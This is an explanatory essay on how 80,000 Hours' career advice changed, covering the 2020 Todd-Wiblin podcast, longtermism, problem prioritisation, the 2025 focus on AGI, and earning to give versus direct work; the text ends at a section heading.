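# Benjamin Todd and Rob Wiblin on how 80,000 Hours' key ideas changed

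## What 80,000 Hours is and what the 2020 episode covers

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011. It is part of effective altruism, a project and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, 40 years). The number also shows why choosing a career deserves careful thought, since spending up to 800 hours on the choice would be worthwhile if it made the career even one per cent better.

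In November 2019 Todd, then chief executive, recorded a conversation about the organisation's core advice with Rob Wiblin, its director of research. *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020) came out on 3 March 2020 as episode 71 of the 80,000 Hours podcast. It runs for nearly three hours and was produced by Keiran Harris. Wiblin said at the start that he already knew most of what Todd would say, so the two spent much of the time on what they were unsure of or had left out of their written advice.

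### From a student talk to an organisation

Todd was studying physics and philosophy when he heard Toby Ord, a philosopher from the same college, argue that the best charities may do a thousand times as much good per pound as others. About a week later he signed the pledge of Ord's society, Giving What We Can, whose members give 10% of their income to effective charities. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd said the obvious next step was to conclude that careers must differ that much too, if only because a person can choose to work at the better charity.

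He and MacAskill found they were planning the same talk on which careers do the most good, so they wrote it together. They gave it in February 2011 to between 20 and 25 people. By Todd's count, about six of them later changed their careers substantially, and one, Richard Batty, suggested starting an organisation.

Such counts need some caution. 80,000 Hours has long measured itself by "plan changes", meaning readers' career changes that it counts as partly caused by its work. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at a large funder, asked some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 figures what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several gave it much less credit than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports her estimate that the evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two.

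Volunteers, most of them still students, ran the organisation as a side project for its first year. It was first called High Impact Careers, then briefly 70,000 Hours, after the opening line of a paper by MacAskill. A poetry professor Todd consulted thought 80,000 had a better rhythm, and MacAskill changed the paper to match. EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* dates the founding to July 2011, while the podcast's notes give 2012, the year the first full-time staff started.

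In November 2011, MacAskill went on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme to argue that a banker who donates may do more good than a charity worker. Todd remembers the team writing and launching the website in a single night before the broadcast, too late for it to appear when people searched for the name. The coverage helped the group raise enough money to hire. It also led people to associate 80,000 Hours for years with earning to give, which means choosing a higher-paying job to donate more.

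The early work was scattered across a blog, talks, a pledge, a small social network for members, and a summer of interns who mostly pursued their own projects. Todd came to see the core as online content to reach people and one-to-one advice to help them decide. In 2015 the team joined Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups, and dropped the advice for a while to concentrate on the website. With about five staff, the website reached roughly 1.5 million views a year by 2017. The team then resumed one-to-one advice. In notes to its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours described its intended audience as talented graduates aged 20 to 40.

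### Why the key ideas page replaced the career guide

Much of that traffic went to the career guide, the organisation's main introductory text before 2019. Todd wrote a lot of it, and it also became a book in 2016. It has about a dozen articles, including several on topics any job-seeker might look up, such as what makes work satisfying.

80,000 Hours replaced the guide in April 2019 with the key ideas page, a summary of over 20,000 words, which the episode follows. Todd gave two reasons. First, core readers wanted the big ideas directly and with a lot of nuance, and he thought the podcast had shown this. Second, some of the most important concepts were getting lost in the guide. His example was career capital (skills, connections, credentials and anything else that puts a person in a better position to have an impact later), which many readers had taken as a reason to go into consulting.

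The new page was for a narrower audience. In its plans for 2019, 80,000 Hours discussed appealing to roughly the top fifth of applicants for its advice, judged partly by their chances of entering a priority path. Priority paths were about ten careers that it had identified as the most promising for people suited to them.

The switch worked less well as communication than 80,000 Hours had hoped. Time spent on the site fell by more than the organisation had expected (80,000 Hours, 2023). Its user survey also suggested that people who changed careers were more likely to have found and used the old guide, the opposite of what the redesign was meant to achieve. That comparison is limited evidence on its own, because the guide had been around for longer and had stayed online. In 2023 the organisation brought back the guide with updated advice and renamed the key ideas material the "advanced series".

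### The order of the advice

Todd lays the advice out as a sequence, and the order matters because each step narrows the next.

It begins with moral values, meaning what counts as making a difference. It then covers which global issues are most pressing and which of them to work on. Next, the reader looks for careers that address the chosen problem. Here it helps to ask which resource or skill is the bottleneck, meaning the one whose shortage most limits progress. If money is the bottleneck, donations help a great deal. Often the bottleneck is people for direct work, which means working on a problem oneself, in research, policy, a non-profit or a company, rather than funding others.

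The result should be a shortlist of long-term options, which strategy then narrows down. Personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to do in a given job compared with others who do it, matters a lot at this stage, as does whether to build career capital first or go straight in. For the final decision, Todd recommends investigating whatever one is most unsure of, then usually taking the "upside option", the one that would do the most good if things went about as well as one could reasonably hope. This requires a clear backup plan, and he suggests reviewing all of this about once a year.

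He also warned listeners not to read the lists of problems and careers as a ranking for everyone. The lists are meant to prompt ideas, and an unusual opportunity can be better than anything on them.

### The moral positions underneath

Wiblin and colleagues state their three values more than they defend them, because a proper defence would require a long philosophical discussion.

Impartial concern for welfare means, roughly, counting everyone's interests equally, whatever their nation, ethnicity or social group, and perhaps whenever they live. Animals' interests count to some degree, though Todd was unsure how much. The term "welfare" is deliberately broad and covers how long, happy and fulfilling lives are and how free they are of needless suffering. Philosophers dispute whether welfare consists of pleasant mental states, satisfied preferences or something else, but Todd said these disputes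 had made little difference to which problems ranked highest.

To show how widely people share this concern, he imagined a button that would make a stranger suffer. Most people would refuse to press it. The example shows that people give strangers some weight, but not that they give them equal weight, and the advice relies on something closer to equal weight.

The position that does most to shape the choice of problems is longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the long-term future. Wiblin had in mind effects more than a hundred years away, possibly more than a thousand. His argument has three premises:

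- The welfare of future people matters at least somewhat, even if it matters less than the welfare of people alive now.
- There could be a vast number of future people, because the universe is very large and will last a very long time, and their lives could be far better than ours.
- Some things that people can do today would make those lives better in a somewhat predictable way. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, for instance, stopping it would have very lasting effects.

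Todd immediately conceded that each of these premises could easily be wrong. But they don't have to be probable, because the argument relies on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of helping a billion people is worth as much as the certainty of helping ten million. If the future might be big enough, a modest chance of improving it can therefore outweigh more certain benefits to people alive now.

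The same reasoning explains the prominence of existential risk, the risk of an event, such as human extinction, that would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Todd added that future people have no votes or money, so governments and markets largely neglect them, and good ways of helping them are therefore likely to be unused.

The episode covers several objections to longtermism. Probably the most important philosophical one comes from person-affecting views, which hold (very roughly) that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. On such a view, it is no great loss in itself that extinction would prevent billions of future lives, so the argument from their number loses most of its force. Wiblin granted that these views are popular and a big challenge to longtermism, but said he didn't find them the most plausible theory and referred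 listeners to an earlier interview with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. To the blunter claim that future people don't matter at all, he answered that this is unlikely to be true, so they still matter in expectation. But this answer applies expected-value reasoning to moral theories as well as to events, and anyone who distrusts multiplying small probabilities by huge stakes will distrust it here too.

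Todd gives a better answer later in the episode, when he points out that nuclear war would be very bad on a wide range of moral views because it would kill people who are alive now. Wiblin says that rough calculations at 80,000 Hours put the cost of saving present lives by reducing catastrophic risks in the same range as cheap healthcare, though he calls them very speculative. If they are even roughly right, someone with a person-affecting view could work on some of the same problems, though without the enormous multipliers.

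Another objection is that our effects on the far future may be huge but too chaotic to steer. Wiblin saw some merit in this, but replied that some actions, such as lowering the chance of nuclear war, have a reasonable chance of making the future better. Todd wanted to judge specific proposals one at a time. That seems the right way to argue about it, but as Wiblin said when discussing how to compare problems, we will probably never know whether such efforts helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

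Todd himself raised the difficulty that factory farming suggests the world has in some ways been getting worse. But he argued that longtermism doesn't depend on progress, because it requires only that the future could go much better or much worse and that people can influence which happens. A pessimist might choose different longtermist projects, such as making sure that factory farming doesn't last. Neither man claimed to be certain, but Todd said he was convinced enough to treat longtermism as one of the most promising areas to explore, partly because so few people were exploring it.

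The last position, moral uncertainty with moderation, limits how far anyone should push the other two. Todd argued that people who promote one set of values at the expense of all others have a poor record, make bad partners for those who only half agree with them, and may be mistaken about what matters. His practical rule was to avoid anything that seems clearly wrong to common sense, even when a calculation of impact supports it. This restrains how people act much more than which problem they pick, which still depends mostly on longtermism.

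### Where the advice had changed

The episode covers 80,000 Hours' advice as it stood in November 2019 and mentions revisions throughout, often in asides about what the organisation used to emphasise. Todd's one general explanation, given in the closing minutes, is that advice changes partly because readers act on it. His example is operations management, the work of keeping an organisation's hiring, finances and offices running. 80,000 Hours had promoted it as a career, a number of readers took such jobs, and the shortage eased. He had said earlier that people from outside the community also turned out to be easier to recruit than expected. Wiblin finds this awkwardly circular, because a forecast that a role will soon be less pressing may come true only if listeners ignore the forecast and take the job.

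The advice moved most on three choices:

- On which problem to work on, it came to lead with existential risks, and with AI in particular, where the later debate has centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.
- On whether to donate or do direct work, it shifted away from the earning to give that had made the organisation known, and towards direct work for most readers.
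- On whether to build credentials first, it moved from recommending prestigious general-purpose jobs towards entering the chosen field at once where a good opening exists.

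## Which problems to work on, and how much weight to give AI risk

Longtermism narrows the choice of problem a lot, because in Todd's view the effects of most actions probably wash out in the long run. But there may be a few periods, which some researchers call "hinges" of history, when something becomes irreversible, so what people do then determines how things go for a very long time. Todd sorted longtermists into two camps by whether they think we are near one.

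### Two camps, then four

The "targeted" camp thinks we can already name some likely hinges, the existential risks that could strike within our lifetimes. 80,000 Hours had picked four of these to work on: AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change.

The other camp had no settled name, though people jokingly called it "boring longtermism", because its members doubt that the present is a special time. They may think the hinge is far off, or just that nobody knows yet what it is. Either way, the sensible thing is to prepare, and Todd described three ways of doing so:

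- Research into which problems matter most, known as global priorities research. This would also help if longtermism itself turned out to be wrong.
- Building capacity, for instance by growing the effective altruism community or by saving money for later. A patient investor's money could compound faster than the world economy grows, though Wiblin wondered whether a foundation would still be around in a thousand years to spend it.
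- Broad improvements that would help with many different dangers, such as better decision-making in large institutions or less risk of war between major powers.

Wiblin was more sceptical of this camp than Todd, who he thought had recently become quite a bit more excited about it. He worried that the work is hard to target, since it is difficult to improve decisions even within one organisation, and nobody knows which of a million organisations will matter at the critical moment. Todd largely agreed, and ranked research and community building a tier above general work on institutions. Wiblin made an exception for relations between the US and China, where a breakdown could clearly do great damage even if nobody can predict how it would happen.

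Todd and Wiblin both wanted people working in each camp, since each approach has diminishing returns and trying several helps show which ones work. Todd said the same uncertainty was the reason to build a community of people willing to switch problems. If 80,000 Hours were convinced that AI was the only problem that mattered, he said, it would probably just build the AI safety community instead.

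By September 2020 Todd had divided the field more finely. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, set out four positions:

- **Patient:** now is no more influential than later periods, so build up money, people and knowledge.
- **Urgent and broad:** the next few decades matter unusually, but we don't know which danger is the key one, so reduce things that make many dangers worse, such as conflict between great powers.
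- **Urgent, targeting existential risks:** we know the main dangers, so work on those directly.
- **Urgent, targeting other lasting changes:** the way people design AI might, for example, decide whether the future achieves 80% or 79% of its possible value.

Todd leaned towards targeting existential risks and ranked the patient view second. The new scheme separates patient longtermists, who want to save for later, from broad longtermists, who want to make society safer now. The 2019 version had grouped them together. Todd suspected that broad work was getting too few resources. Many longtermists might be happy to put 10% of their resources into it, but he thought the actual share was much less than a couple of per cent.

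He also explained that the choice between patience and urgency makes the most practical difference when the influential period is short. In a model by the researcher Phil Trammell, someone who thinks the next century is unusually influential would give away a couple of per cent of their money each year, and a patient longtermist perhaps one percentage point less. Someone who thinks the next decade is unusually influential would give more like 10%. In its later thinking about AI, 80,000 Hours came to see the influential period as short.

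### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve some fraction of the problem, which for a longtermist means how much doing so would help the long-term future. Neglectedness is how few resources already go into the problem. Solvability is how much progress extra effort would produce.

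How much more good a dollar does on a neglected problem depends on how quickly returns diminish. Wiblin assumed that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. If the total good done is k × log(R), where R is the resources spent on the problem and k reflects its scale and solvability, then the next dollar does k/R of good. When two problems have the same k but one already gets a thousand times as much money, the next dollar does a thousand times as much good on the less-funded one.

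Todd's spending figures, from November 2019, are now out of date. He gave about $1 trillion a year for US education, a couple of hundred billion dollars for climate change worldwide, and only tens of millions each for AI safety research and the worst biological risks. If climate change gets $200 billion and AI safety gets $20 million, the ratio is 10,000 to 1, which matches Todd's rough figure. The ratio of US education spending to AI safety spending is then 50,000 to 1.

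This gap comes from neglectedness alone. Todd thought scale also favoured the existential risks, because the effect of most other work on the far future is unclear. To cancel out both advantages, AI safety would have to be something like 10,000 times harder to make progress on than climate change. Todd thought it was, if anything, easier, because so few people had tried.

Some evidence supports the calculation's assumption about returns. Todd's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, which researchers have kept going only by repeatedly doubling their effort. But Wiblin limited the assumption to problems that already have serious money or serious numbers of people, and it isn't obvious that a field with tens of millions of dollars qualified. The formula also implies that the value of the next dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero, so it is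 least reliable for the problems it favours most. The evidence on solvability was mainly that people who had gone into these fields seemed to be making progress.

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) estimated that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI, compared with millions on conventional social issues. The ratio is very roughly 1 to 1,000. It isn't directly comparable with the 2019 ratio, which used dollars instead of people and different comparison groups, but it is more useful for someone deciding now what to work on.

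### Why the real gap is probably smaller

Todd said the naive numbers were probably too high. One reason is spillover, which the community calls "funging", where one person's choice changes what others do. If many people work on global poverty, the problem looks better handled, and someone who would have joined them may go into AI safety instead. Some of the effort put into poverty then effectively goes to AI safety.

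Even a tiny amount of this limits how large the ratio can be. Say a dollar spent on AI safety does 1 unit of good, and a dollar spent on some ordinary problem does 1/10,000 of a unit directly. Now suppose that for every $1,000 given to the ordinary problem, $1 of other people's money moves to AI safety. Each dollar given to the ordinary problem also does 1/1,000 of a unit of good indirectly, for a total of 0.0011 units. The ratio falls from 10,000 to about 900. Even if that dollar did no direct good, the ratio would be only 1,000.

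Todd chose 1 in 1,000 as an illustration, and nobody had measured the true rate. The argument also depends on the displaced money going to the top problem or one nearly as good. Todd thought this might happen on quite a large scale. Bill Gates, for example, had said that AI safety was important but that he was sticking with global health. Todd speculated that Gates might switch if nobody were working on AI safety.

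Side effects limit the ratio in a similar way. Better schools might make people wiser and so help the long-term future a little, and if this were 1/100 as effective as targeted work, the ratio could be at most 100. Todd found this argument less convincing. He wouldn't have been surprised if education had 10,000 times less leverage, because it isn't directed at any particular turning point.

A field's current budget is also an incomplete measure of its neglectedness. Few laboratories describe themselves as working on ageing, but decades of general biomedical research have indirectly helped those that do. Future spending counts too, because neglectedness depends on the total spent before the critical moment, and urgent problems that nobody is working on tend to attract resources. Wiblin and colleagues did not quantify this correction, which may be the largest one for AI, where interest can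 grow quickly.

These corrections reflect a disagreement about how surprising a huge gap would be. If it seems absurd to you that one person could do as much good as 100,000 others, you would need much stronger evidence than anyone has to accept the calculation. But this intuition assumes that someone would already have taken such good opportunities, and hardly anyone is trying to improve the far future. Todd cited a rule of thumb from an old blog post by Paul Christiano that if most people care about something 1% as much as you do, you can expect to have about 100 times the impact by focusing on it.

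For an overall estimate, Todd cited a survey from the year before, in which 80,000 Hours had asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how they would trade off a dollar to the community's Long Term Future Fund against a dollar to its global health fund. The median respondent thought the long-term fund was about 20 times as effective, with opinions ranging about a factor of ten either way. Todd noted that the respondents were probably selected for their interest in longtermism, so 20 may well be too high. The survey also measured only what these people believed, and they had no way to observe the funds' relative effectiveness.

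He then guessed, though nobody had asked them, that the leaders would rate the global health fund about 100 times higher than a typical US charity, largely because the people it helps are about 100 times poorer. Multiplying this by the earlier ratio gives 2,000, which Todd called super speculative. That is twice the ceiling in his own spillover example, so either the 2,000 or the ceiling must be wrong, or both.

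Still, the practical conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If the gap were only a factor of 100, one year on the better problem would do as much good as a century on the other. But the estimates can't be used to rank the top problems against each other. Todd didn't know whether work on biological risks was slightly better than work on nuclear security, or 10 or even 100 times better, and he thought an unusually good personal fit could sometimes outweigh differences between problems.

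### From seeming too focused on AI to not focused enough

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but readers' impressions of how much it prioritises AI have varied much more than the ranking. Between about 2017 and 2019, its content gave the impression that AI was almost all it cared about. In November 2019, the month Todd and Wiblin recorded the episode, someone complained on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours really only wanted to get people into AI safety.

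In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, informally polled several highly engaged community members on what they thought 80,000 Hours believed, then asked the staff what they actually believed. The community members thought the organisation valued AI careers 2 to 5 times more, relative to other longtermist priorities, than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go into AI as it actually did. The sample was tiny, but these people followed 80,000 Hours closely, so less engaged readers may well have been further off.

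80,000 Hours responded with longer lists of problems and careers, and with a podcast episode in which the researcher Ben Garfinkel critiqued the classic arguments for AI risk. It decided against announcing that most of the community should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had left a much stronger impression than intended. It may have overcorrected anyway, since in a July 2022 note it judged that its recent content had probably understated how much priority it gave to AI.

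### The March 2025 decision

In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It gave three reasons. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a window to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and thought it was well placed to help people use that window.

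80,000 Hours did not change its ranking of problems, but it greatly changed what it planned to publish. Existing articles would stay online, but readers shouldn't expect new ones on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. About 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and 80,000 Hours tentatively expected the share to be around 80% over the following two years. It still didn't think that everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. A version on its own website, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, adds that its values had not changed.

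Many replies on the EA Forum were critical. One commenter, Rocky, was excited about the new direction but wanted it under a separate name, arguing that no small new project could quickly replace a trusted adviser that covered many causes. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website, but building a new audience would take years and the matter was urgent. They also thought being impartial between causes meant telling people which problem they believed was most pressing.

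That last point is fair, and some critics of the decision agreed that openness was better than an appearance of neutrality. The Chicago organisers had already felt uneasy about presenting 80,000 Hours as a source of advice on every cause. But the loss is still real, since 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Niel Bowerman, its chief executive, answered that bringing people into the community was not its purpose, but that does little to help the groups that had relied on it to do so.

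Zach, who works on AI himself, raised a more philosophical objection. He argued that shorter timelines don't show that AGI is more dangerous, and that ranking existential risk above global health or animal welfare may require giving enormous weight to small chances of affecting a vast future. Arden Koehler, who had interviewed Todd in 2020 and now ran the website, thought the risks were high enough that the ranking didn't require this, though she allowed that it might require some concern for future beings. Zach thought her view was reasonable but still too doubtful for a general organisation to concentrate so heavily on one problem.

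Others disliked how the change came about. BiologyTranslated, in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, complained that there had been no public warning, which would have given other advisers time to fill the gap. One commenter replied that the announcement only made official what had long been true, and BiologyTranslated came to partly agree.

A commenter, Håkon, asked about the damage to 80,000 Hours' reputation if the forecast was wrong and AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities. Koehler conceded that its reputation might suffer, and said that slow progress would probably be bad for the organisation's impact but better for the world. Another commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030.

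This seems the most useful of the suggestions, because it would take little effort and the decision depends heavily on a forecast that can be tested against events. 80,000 Hours had said it would identify signs that the plan was going wrong, while keeping a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Its 2026 strategy contains no specific trigger, only a general commitment to change its priorities if 80,000 Hours no longer thinks AI is the most pressing problem.

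The early results are encouraging but inconclusive. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported more energy among staff and said that engagement hours in 2025 were already more than double the 2024 total. Most of that growth came from video, including a film about an AI scenario that drew 5.1 million views. The organisation admitted that the review was more positively framed than usual, and viewing hours don't measure career changes. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports growth to 50 staff and a new edition of the career guide with two extra chapters on AI.

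80,000 Hours' decision to cut back its general community building and move the effort to AI mostly fits what Todd said in 2019, that an organisation convinced it was all about AI would probably just build the AI safety community. But 80,000 Hours never claimed to be that convinced, and openly called the shift a bet. Its expectations about timing had changed. The benefits of building a flexible community come later, so it is worth less if the critical period might arrive within five years. Todd's case for a mix of approaches also applied to the community as a whole, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports that community, said it would carry on promoting general principles across causes. So the move is defensible on the 2019 reasoning, provided that others keep the alternatives going.

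### More than one AI problem

Some of the old uncertainty about which problem matters most is now about which AI problem matters most. In 2025, 80,000 Hours published articles on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society bit by bit. It also dropped "meta" problems from its main list for simplicity. The "meta" label would naturally cover the research and community building favoured by Todd's second camp.

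In an interview recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd argued for a wider view of AI risk (Qureshi, 2026). He said people tend to hear the term and think only of the alignment problem, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. He compared what is coming to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Concentration of power, for instance, is largely a social and geopolitical problem that needs many people without technical training, while protection against engineered pandemics mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. He also mentioned that AI systems could be sentient. He still thought misalignment and loss of control were probably the most important and neglected risks.

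In its strategy published that month, 80,000 Hours gives misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks as examples of its focus, and calls such issues the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin". The examples don't include nuclear war and extreme climate change, the other two targeted risks from 2019.

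## Donating from a high salary or working on the problem directly

Someone who has chosen a problem can work on it directly or donate to fund other people's work. 80,000 Hours became famous for recommending donations, but since 2015 it has often explained that it prefers direct work for most readers.

### The case for the banker

In 2011 the argument for donating from a high salary was mostly arithmetic. MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, told the BBC that one aid worker can do only a limited amount of good directly, while a banker's donations might help ten times as many people. Keen (2011), a blogger who wrote about the coverage that day, reported the calculation behind this. Using typical pay in investment banking and the cost of treating tuberculosis, MacAskill estimated that a banker who gave away half their income could save 10,000 lives. His launch post, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's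 *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), gives the same figure for every member of 80,000 Hours, each of whom could expect to save over 10,000 lives.

That estimate now looks much too high. A commenter under the post put the banker's earnings at £6 million. If the banker donates half of that, saving 10,000 lives would mean a cost of £300 per life. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* quotes an interview in which Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who earned to give until 2022, used a figure of about $5,000 per life, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that cost, the banker saves about a tenth as many people. This is still hundreds of lives, so the basic argument holds, but the comparison with other careers is much closer.

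MacAskill made a fuller case in 2013, in *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*. Someone who did well in finance and donated half their earnings could pay for two charity workers to take their place. But he thought the most important reason was that some charities do far more good than others with the same money. Training a guide dog for one blind person costs about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, costs less than $25. A donor can move their money to a better charity more often than a charity worker can change jobs.

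*Earning to give vs. altruistic career choice revisited*, a reply to the article, disputes the comparison with two charity workers. MacAskill's example required a salary of around $500,000 a year, which only about 1% of Americans earn. People who can earn that much without being unusually suited to finance have skills that transfer well, so they could plausibly do more good than two or three typical charity workers by working directly on an important problem. I think this was a good objection, and 80,000 Hours' later advice relies on a similar argument.

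### Was it ever the main recommendation?

Todd told Wiblin and colleagues that 80,000 Hours had never, even at the start, thought earning to give was typically the best option, and some evidence supports him. The first lecture argued that earning to give could beat most ordinary social-impact jobs, but its second half covered careers in research, advocacy and government that might be even better. *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, a summary of an early public debate, reports that Todd and his colleague Farquhar called "professional philanthropy" one option alongside research and advocacy. Todd also turned down a job in finance to run 80,000 Hours.

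According to a 2015 post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, MacAskill admitted that pushing the idea so heavily had been "a marketing strategy", and that 80,000 Hours had believed "at least a large proportion of people" should become high earners in order to donate. This doesn't strictly contradict Todd's account, since a large proportion can be less than half, but Todd makes the early position sound closer to the later one than it probably was.

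Readers took away a simpler message. *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, a 2011 announcement, sums up the project as claiming that bankers and entrepreneurs can do more good than aid workers. At an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014, the team found that many attendees, supposedly the people who knew them best, saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. 80,000 Hours counts this among its mistakes. The press loved earning to give, but the organisation thought it could have done much more to correct the impression, which had put off people who might have been interested.

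In July 2015, MacAskill asked the 80,000 Hours staff what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term (80,000 Hours, 2015). He answered 15%, Todd answered 20%, and the median was 15%. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested 50% or even 80%, partly because each employee of an effective altruism organisation could put so much funding to use.

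Both sides were guessing, and the staff figure was just a straw poll. But only 10% of attendees at the community's main conference planned to earn to give as their long-term route to impact, a smaller share than even the staff recommended. So the misunderstanding had probably not pushed too many committed people into finance. Its main harm may have been to discourage other people from getting involved at all.

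### When money stopped being the main shortage

Todd attributed the change mainly to the rapid growth in funding for longtermist work over the five years before the 2020 episode, especially from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. This left what he called an overhang, with money available but too few people able to do the research, work in policy or start organisations. Smaller donors still mattered, because Open Philanthropy often paid only about half of an organisation's budget so that the organisation wouldn't depend on a single funder.

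The shift from global health to AI safety also mattered. In global health, people already know many things that work, and the bottlenecks are money and delivery. Todd thought GiveWell's top charities could use roughly another $100 million, and that GiveWell could find more opportunities if it looked. AI safety was at a much earlier stage, and donors couldn't hire experts who didn't exist yet. Technical researchers had only recently shown that they could make progress on concrete problems, and people working on the political side were still trying to define the questions.

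Donors can pay to train people, though. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* credits philanthropy with supporting the fellowships and courses that made the field's growth possible. A shortage of people is therefore partly the result of too little funding several years earlier, and the 2019 advice may have distinguished too sharply between a shortage of people and a shortage of money.

Since then the funding argument has become much stronger. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, as Wiblin assumed when comparing problems, a hundredfold increase in funding makes the next dollar about a hundredth as useful, other things being equal. The risks now look nearer and there are more projects to fund, but those changes would have to be very large to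 cancel out the drop. In 2019 Wiblin wondered whether money might look scarcer again in five years, but it became far more plentiful.

The new shortage includes people to give the money away. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct over $30 million in their first year. He says that if Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually stays in an account for another year. For comparison, Kaufman and his wife Julia Wise donated about $2 million over 13 years. A grantmaker spends other people's money, so their impact should be measured by how much sooner or better they spend it, not by the total. Coefficient wants more applicants and is also 80,000 Hours' biggest funder, which is a reason for some caution about these claims. Even so, a small improvement in how someone spends $30 million a year can be worth more than most people could ever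 donate.

### Is changing one career worth a lifetime of work?

Todd chose 80,000 Hours over finance because of what he called the multiplier argument. If you persuade one person to move into a very high-impact career, you may do as much good as you would in your entire career. If you did that once a year for 40 years, you would add 40 careers. Todd expected to persuade many more than one person a year.

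The argument depends on how many of those people would have changed careers anyway. In a 2019 follow-up, Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. Halving the 40 careers leaves 20, so the correction alone does little to weaken the argument.

More worryingly, 80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too optimistic about how easy it is to cause "trajectory changes", which send people in a long-term direction they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It distinguished these from "speed-ups", which get people sooner to where they were already heading. Trajectory changes were especially hard to cause among people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the community helps people change careers anyway. Five of the changes 80,000 Hours had put in its top category no longer met the standard.

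Suppose an adviser helps one person a year move into high-impact work two years sooner. After 40 years this comes to 80 extra years of high-impact work, or about two careers, compared with 40 careers if each person had really changed direction. Even two is an overestimate, because the adviser's colleagues deserve some of the credit and people gain useful skills in the years before they switch, which 80,000 Hours found it had not properly accounted for. So the multiplier argument still works if a reasonable fraction of the changes are real changes of direction, but it weakens quickly if most are speed-ups.

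It also isn't really an argument against donating. Kaufman and Wise gave money to 80,000 Hours in 2012, which helped pay for the same career changes. Whether it was better to join 80,000 Hours or fund it depended on whether it was shorter of talent or money, and by 2017 the organisation thought it was shorter of talent.

### From replacing one person to arranging a community

Much of the early advice relied on replaceability, the idea that if you turn down a job, someone else will take it. The Mancunion's *Should students become bankers to end poverty?* shows how students used it to argue that if you refuse a banking job on ethical grounds, another person will take it and none of the salary will go to the poor. The same reasoning makes charity jobs look less valuable, since a charity can usually hire someone else. One commenter on the 2011 launch post applied it to contract killing, arguing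 that a hit man could earn ten times as much as a banker, fund several dozen charity workers, and point out that somebody else would do the killing anyway.

By 2015, 80,000 Hours had decided that it had presented the argument too simply. It still thought many of its earlier uses of the argument were correct, but it did not think they justified taking harmful jobs or avoiding direct work. It worried that it had encouraged some people to turn down jobs they should have accepted at high-impact organisations.

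Todd told Wiblin and colleagues that the old approach was "single player", because you treated everyone else's choices as fixed and looked for the best remaining gap. But if the runner-up for a job shares your values, taking it frees them to do something else useful. The later advice is therefore about how to spread a whole group of people across the available jobs. Todd suggested working out the ideal allocation, seeing where the community falls furthest short of it, and then considering what you are unusually good at compared with the others.

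His example was AI timelines. If you think powerful AI will probably arrive soon, but nearly everyone who agrees with you is already preparing for that, you might do more good by preparing for AI that arrives in 50 or 100 years, even though you think this is less likely. This is because each kind of work has diminishing returns. Wiblin added that someone who expects long timelines, but is better at the work that matters if AI arrives soon, could do that work and free somebody else for the long-term work.

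This can lead to odd results within a small team. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, are starting an institute and one of them has to raise the money. Ana's research would be worth 10 and her fundraising 6, while Ben's research would be worth 5 and his fundraising 4. The total is 14 if Ben fundraises and 11 if Ana does. So Ben should fundraise, even though Ana is better at it and his own research would be worth more than his fundraising.

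Todd said in 2019 that 80,000 Hours was still quite uncertain about this. One weakness of the argument is that the person you free up has to find something useful to do, and they may be rejected again if there are many more good candidates than jobs.

### "Talent gaps" and the people who couldn't get hired

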